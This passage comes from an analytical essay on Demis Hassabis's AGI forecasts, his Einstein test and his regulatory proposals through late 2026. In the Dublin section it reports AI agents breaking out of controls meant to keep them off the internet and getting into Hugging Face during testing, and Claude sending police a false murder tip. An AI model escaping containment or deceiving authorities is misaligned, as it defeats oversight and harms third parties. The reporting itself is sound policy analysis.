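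Patel also asked about the many people paid to label data and rate models' answers. Hassabis thought AI systems could rate one another for routine purposes, with humans checking a sample at the end. According to Axios, OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra was its first model whose training other models had played a significant role in supervising. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically instead of using a rater. Hassabis correctly predicted a shift toward AI raters, although Anthropic had already published a method for training on AI feedback in 2022. It is harder to say whether AI now does most of the rating, because laboratories rarely publish the proportions.

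### Has AGI already arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks AGI has probably arrived. He ended his presentation of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Elsewhere in the briefing he was more guarded, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the era had begun, according to Gizmodo. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that he thought AGI had arrived, but he put the chance of thousands of agents building another Nvidia at zero, as 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*.

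Brockman's claim was doubtful even by his own company's standard, which requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, far short of a majority, though the index covers only freelance projects, which are one kind of work.

Hassabis sets a stricter standard for AGI, requiring every human cognitive ability and consistency across them. At IISc he complained that systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad yet make mistakes on fairly simple problems worded in a certain way. In October, a month after Brockman's announcement, he still placed AGI two to three years away.

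### The Einstein test

When asked at IISc what would convince him, Hassabis proposed training a system on knowledge up to "say 1911" and seeing if it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (The institute's transcript prints 1950, an obvious slip.) Kanchwala (2026) gives the same dates in *'It's Soon'*. 程 describes a different version, in which the system is given only the science of 1901 and has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

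The test is harder with a cutoff of 1901 than with one of 1911. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration have indistinguishable local effects, so the system would start with two of the main ingredients. With the earlier cutoff it would have neither. With either cutoff, a system might fail because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, or pass because a later textbook had slipped into its training data.

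The test is also harder than Hassabis's definition seems to require, since almost no human could have discovered general relativity. On Decoder, he did not specify which humans AGI has to match, but under this test it would have to match one of the greatest physicists who ever lived. A system that passed could still be bad at something ordinary and so fail to meet his definition.

He had been working towards the test for some time. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AI could play Go at a world champion's level, but asked, "could a system invent Go?" He was distinguishing proving a conjecture from thinking of one worth proving. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, turned this into a longer argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), which divides discovery into three kinds of inference. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction derives consequences from premises, and abduction proposes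 a new explanation. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and that nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Language models could perhaps do the deductions, but he considers them "structurally incapable" of the abduction that comes first.

That last step seems too strong. A system could propose many candidate assumptions, some by analogy with other theories, deduce what follows from each, and keep those that fit the few known facts. This might be too inefficient to work, but then the obstacle would be search and judgement rather than structure.

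### Proofs and conjectures

The distinction matters more after AI's mathematical results of late 2026. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic spheres, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

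People had posed all three questions, one of them in 1859. By Hassabis's standard, the results are major achievements in proof, but they leave open whether AI can find a question that mathematicians will care about for the next 150 years. Answers in mathematics are also easy to check, an advantage Hassabis mentioned at Davos. Govindan Rangarajan, the director of IISc, predicted at the February event that progress in the field would surprise the public.

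Still, the distinction between proving and inventing is less clear than it was when Hassabis drew it. A model had to come up with that algorithm and those spheres, which nobody had before. And general relativity was itself partly an answer to the existing question of how to reconcile gravity with special relativity. The 2026 results make it harder to believe that AI can only rearrange what people already know, though they don't pass the Einstein test.

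### Unsolved problems and short timelines

Critics of short timelines see a contradiction in Hassabis's position. In January 2025 he listed several abilities that AI lacked and, in his next answer, said AGI was three to five years away. Researchers had worked on some of those problems for decades, and he didn't seem sure that his list was complete. The critics add that most of the industry's money goes into scaling rather than new science. They suspect that forecasting each problem separately would produce a later date.

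The age of a problem is a poor guide to how soon it will be solved. Reasoning was still on Hassabis's list of missing abilities in January 2025 and had mostly dropped off it a year later, while the Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when it was resolved. Hassabis said at IISc that about half of his team worked on the next frontier and half on immediate priorities. He said this before August, and the pressure to catch up could change the balance.

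Forecasting each problem separately is useful, but the chance of solving them all depends on how they are related. Suppose four abilities are missing and each has an 80% chance of arriving within five years. If they are independent, the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a single advance would supply all of them, it is 80%. One advance could plausibly supply both continual learning and memory, since a system that kept the right things from its experience would be well on the way to both. It is less obvious that the same advance would produce an Einstein.

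The objection therefore counts against holding short timelines with much confidence, though it doesn't show that they are impossible. If the four problems were independent, a 75% chance of solving them all would require about a 93% chance of solving each, and Hassabis has never explained why anyone should be that sure. The objection is strongest against his estimate of two to three years, which leaves much less time for new inventions than the ten years he allowed on Decoder.

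## His views on risk and regulation in 2023 and since

Hassabis's forecast meant that governments and laboratories might have less than a decade to put in place any safeguards they wanted before AGI arrived. On Decoder, he explained what he wanted them to do in that time, and nearly three and a half years later it is possible to check how much of it they have done.

### A "creative tension"

About six weeks before the episode came out, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Sam Altman both signed it. Patel said the signatories seemed to want regulation before "raw capitalism" drove everyone off a cliff, and asked how Hassabis reconciled this with Google's need to beat other companies. Hassabis called it "a creative tension"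 and said Google wanted to be "bold and responsible".

He did not explain which of the two would take priority if they conflicted. He cited social media as a warning, whose unintended consequences had become clear only some 15 years later, and he wanted AI developers to look for such problems in advance. But social media companies had been competing for users, much as Google was competing with OpenAI in 2023.

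Hassabis didn't think extinction from AI was likely, didn't know the timescale, and thought AI systems at the time were nowhere near that dangerous. But he wanted people to start thinking about the question before they were "on the eve" of needing an answer. He proposed using "the next five, 10, whatever it is years" for research and for discussions with governments, academics and civil society.

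Above all, Hassabis wanted better tests. He said that passing a good one would show that a system was safe and reliable in particular ways. Patel objected that connecting several AI systems can produce behaviour nobody predicted, and that no rigorous test exists for this. Hassabis agreed that researchers should study the problem ahead of time. He warned that bad actors, whether individuals or states, might exploit such behaviour, though the best-known incidents of 2026 involved AI agents that did not need a bad actor to set them off.

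### The laptop question

Patel then imagined the United States, the EU and China agreeing on rules while North Korea or Iran ignored them. Hassabis said this could happen, which was why he had been telling the British, American and European authorities that safeguards should ideally be international. He called that "by far the best state" but didn't know how likely it was, given the tensions between countries.

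Patel then asked whether Hassabis would accept limits on what a MacBook could do, and whether governments would have to tell Intel to restrict its chips. A government can hold Google to account because Google has data centres and executives, but it has much less control over someone who downloads an open-source model and runs it on a MacBook.

Hassabis said he worried that open models, which speed up science and help small developers, also help people who want to do harm. He thought that open access was acceptable for the time being because the systems weren't very powerful, but that governments would have to decide within a few years how to restrict or monitor it. "I don't have any answers for you," he said, because he considered it a question for the whole of society.

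His answer was candid, but it left his other requests incomplete. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so a safety test helps only if it happens before publication and the developer respects the result.

### From CERN to Wall Street

In 2025 Hassabis called for two international bodies. One would bring countries together for frontier AGI research, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The other would monitor unsafe projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear programmes. A joint laboratory would reduce the pressure to rush the most dangerous work, but it would need the kind of agreement between governments that he had doubted on Decoder.

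Hassabis next proposed a plan that one government could start alone. On 14 July 2026, he argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States should set up a standards body for frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. It would resemble FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts. Staff would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.

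Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Fortune (2026) reported this as at least 30 days, which is much stricter, since Hassabis's wording would allow a company to submit its model the night before launch. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them to enter the American market. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

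Hassabis wanted the watchdog running within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He called Washington's treatment of Anthropic that June "a bit of a wake-up call". An export-control order had frozen the company's strongest models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow.

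His rivals also wanted oversight but disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared Hassabis's plan with those of Dario Amodei, who proposed a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and Altman, who proposed an American-led international forum modeled on the IAEA. Hassabis had used the IAEA as one of his own models a year earlier. In June, company leaders had offered the G7 a shared system of standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept if they and civil society helped write the standards and could enforce them. The concern about enforcement also applies to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, when a company in a hurry could skip the test.

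He also now had a partial answer to the laptop question. He told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have dangerous cyber capabilities, and graver biological and nuclear ones, that no government could control. He therefore suggested that the rules could cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why foreign companies would submit to American approval when the only incentive he offered was access to the American market. That incentive is weakest for developers that give their models away.

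The threshold is another weakness. Hassabis would keep updating the benchmarks that define a frontier model and exempt every model below them. If the threshold rises with the state of the art, a model that needed testing in 2026 might not need it in 2028, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but many more models would need testing as ordinary ones improved.

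The plan is also some evidence that Hassabis believes his forecast dates for AGI, because asking for tests and a possible slowdown could harm his company more than naming a year in an interview. But Google was behind its rivals in July 2026, and a coordinated slowdown does less harm to a laboratory that is behind. Still, he had been asking for tests and international rules since at least 2023, so Google's position that summer can't fully explain the proposal.

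### Dublin and "wrong regulation"

On 14 October, at an AI summit in Dublin, Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots". He said the systems weren't yet powerful enough to do major damage, but that this could change in the next year or couple of years "if we don't do more work" on security (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*, 2026).

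刘 (2026) described several of the incidents in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号*. During one of OpenAI's internal security tests, agents broke through the controls meant to keep them off the internet and got into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another test, Anthropic's Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which a spam filter caught. Hassabis told the summit that AI developers should borrow safety practices from biology and the nuclear industry, and that the world would eventually need an international standards body. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar measures.

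About a week later, the Wall Street Journal published its profile of Hassabis, in which, Kanchwala reported, he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala thought this was in tension with the Dublin warning. In 程's longer Chinese version, Hassabis says it is completely wrong to regulate now what people don't yet fully understand, because the rules would almost certainly be bad.

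Hassabis's October preference for "no regulation" over bad rules is hard to reconcile with his proposed standards body, because barring a model from the American market for failing a test is regulation in any ordinary sense. In July, he had written that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology" and that this called for urgent action, but in October he used the same lack of understanding as a reason to hold back. If a lack of understanding makes bad rules almost inevitable, it should also spoil the tests his standards body would write. Having no regulation was also close to the situation he had complained about in July.

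In his defence, he designed the body for people who don't yet understand the technology. Its experts would revise their tests perhaps every quarter, and passing would become compulsory only after the tests had been shown to work. A legislature that writes detailed technical requirements into a statute may need years to correct a mistake. In June, Hassabis had asked for "fleet-footed", "smart regulation", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and in Dublin he wanted certification that was "proportionate with the risks" and could change quickly. On this reading, the October remark was a warning about rigid laws, and a magazine profile had room for only its bluntest part.

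The defence removes most of the contradiction if he means voluntary testing now and binding rules later, but the timing of the binding rules then becomes crucial. In July he thought compulsory tests "could quickly follow" the voluntary ones, but in his October remark he did not say how much understanding would be enough.

Nor does the remark settle whether to regulate, even if it is true. Let p be the chance that a rule turns out wrong, C the harm that a wrong rule does and B the good that a right one does, both compared with having no rule. Regulating is worthwhile on average if

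(1 − p) × B > p × C

If a rule has a 90% chance of being wrong, then to be worth adopting it must do more than nine times as much good if it is right as it does harm if it is wrong. Few rules for ordinary products would meet that standard, but a rule that might prevent a catastrophe as large as the one in the 2023 statement could meet it easily. The harm from a wrong rule may also be large, though, since it could delay new medicines or persuade people that a dangerous model is safe.

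### What exists in late 2026

Governments and companies now test AI models much more than they did in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute examines models, and the United States has pushed developers to submit them a month before release, ITPro reported. But the tests still fall far short of what Hassabis wanted. In his essay, he still asked for tests that laboratories couldn't see in advance, so that they couldn't tune their models to pass. Testing for dangerous abilities has itself become a source of risk, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a security evaluation.

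California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). This gives outsiders information they could not demand in 2023, but developers still do not have to pass an independent test before releasing a model. Three bills in Congress would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

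The EU has gone further. 刘 reported that in October the EU's AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside systems during testing, and that serious violations can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. European law therefore already applies to American laboratories, although EU commissioner Michael McGrath told the Dublin summit that the EU could not do the job alone.

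The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is closer to the international agreement Hassabis described to Patel. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, which supports his doubts about geopolitics. Google did not sign either. Hassabis no longer ran its AI laboratory by then, but Google's absence weakens the case that its policy matches his views on international standards.

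### The time left to prepare

By early December 2026, about 41 months had passed since the Decoder interview. Hassabis had estimated that there were five to ten years to prepare, so this was just over two-thirds of the shorter estimate and about a third of the longer one. If AGI arrives between October 2028 and October 2029, as he now expects, the time for preparation will have lasted 63 to 75 months, and more than half of it has already passed.

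His plan for a standards body would use up much of the time left. On an optimistic schedule, the body would open in January 2027 and take a year to show that its tests work, and Congress would take another six months to make them compulsory. Binding tests would then begin in July 2028, three months before the earliest date in his forecast. By his estimate, dangerous capabilities could have reached open-source models about six months before the tests began. If AGI arrives in July 2033 instead, the same schedule would leave five years to correct mistakes, and waiting for a better understanding of the technology would be far less risky.
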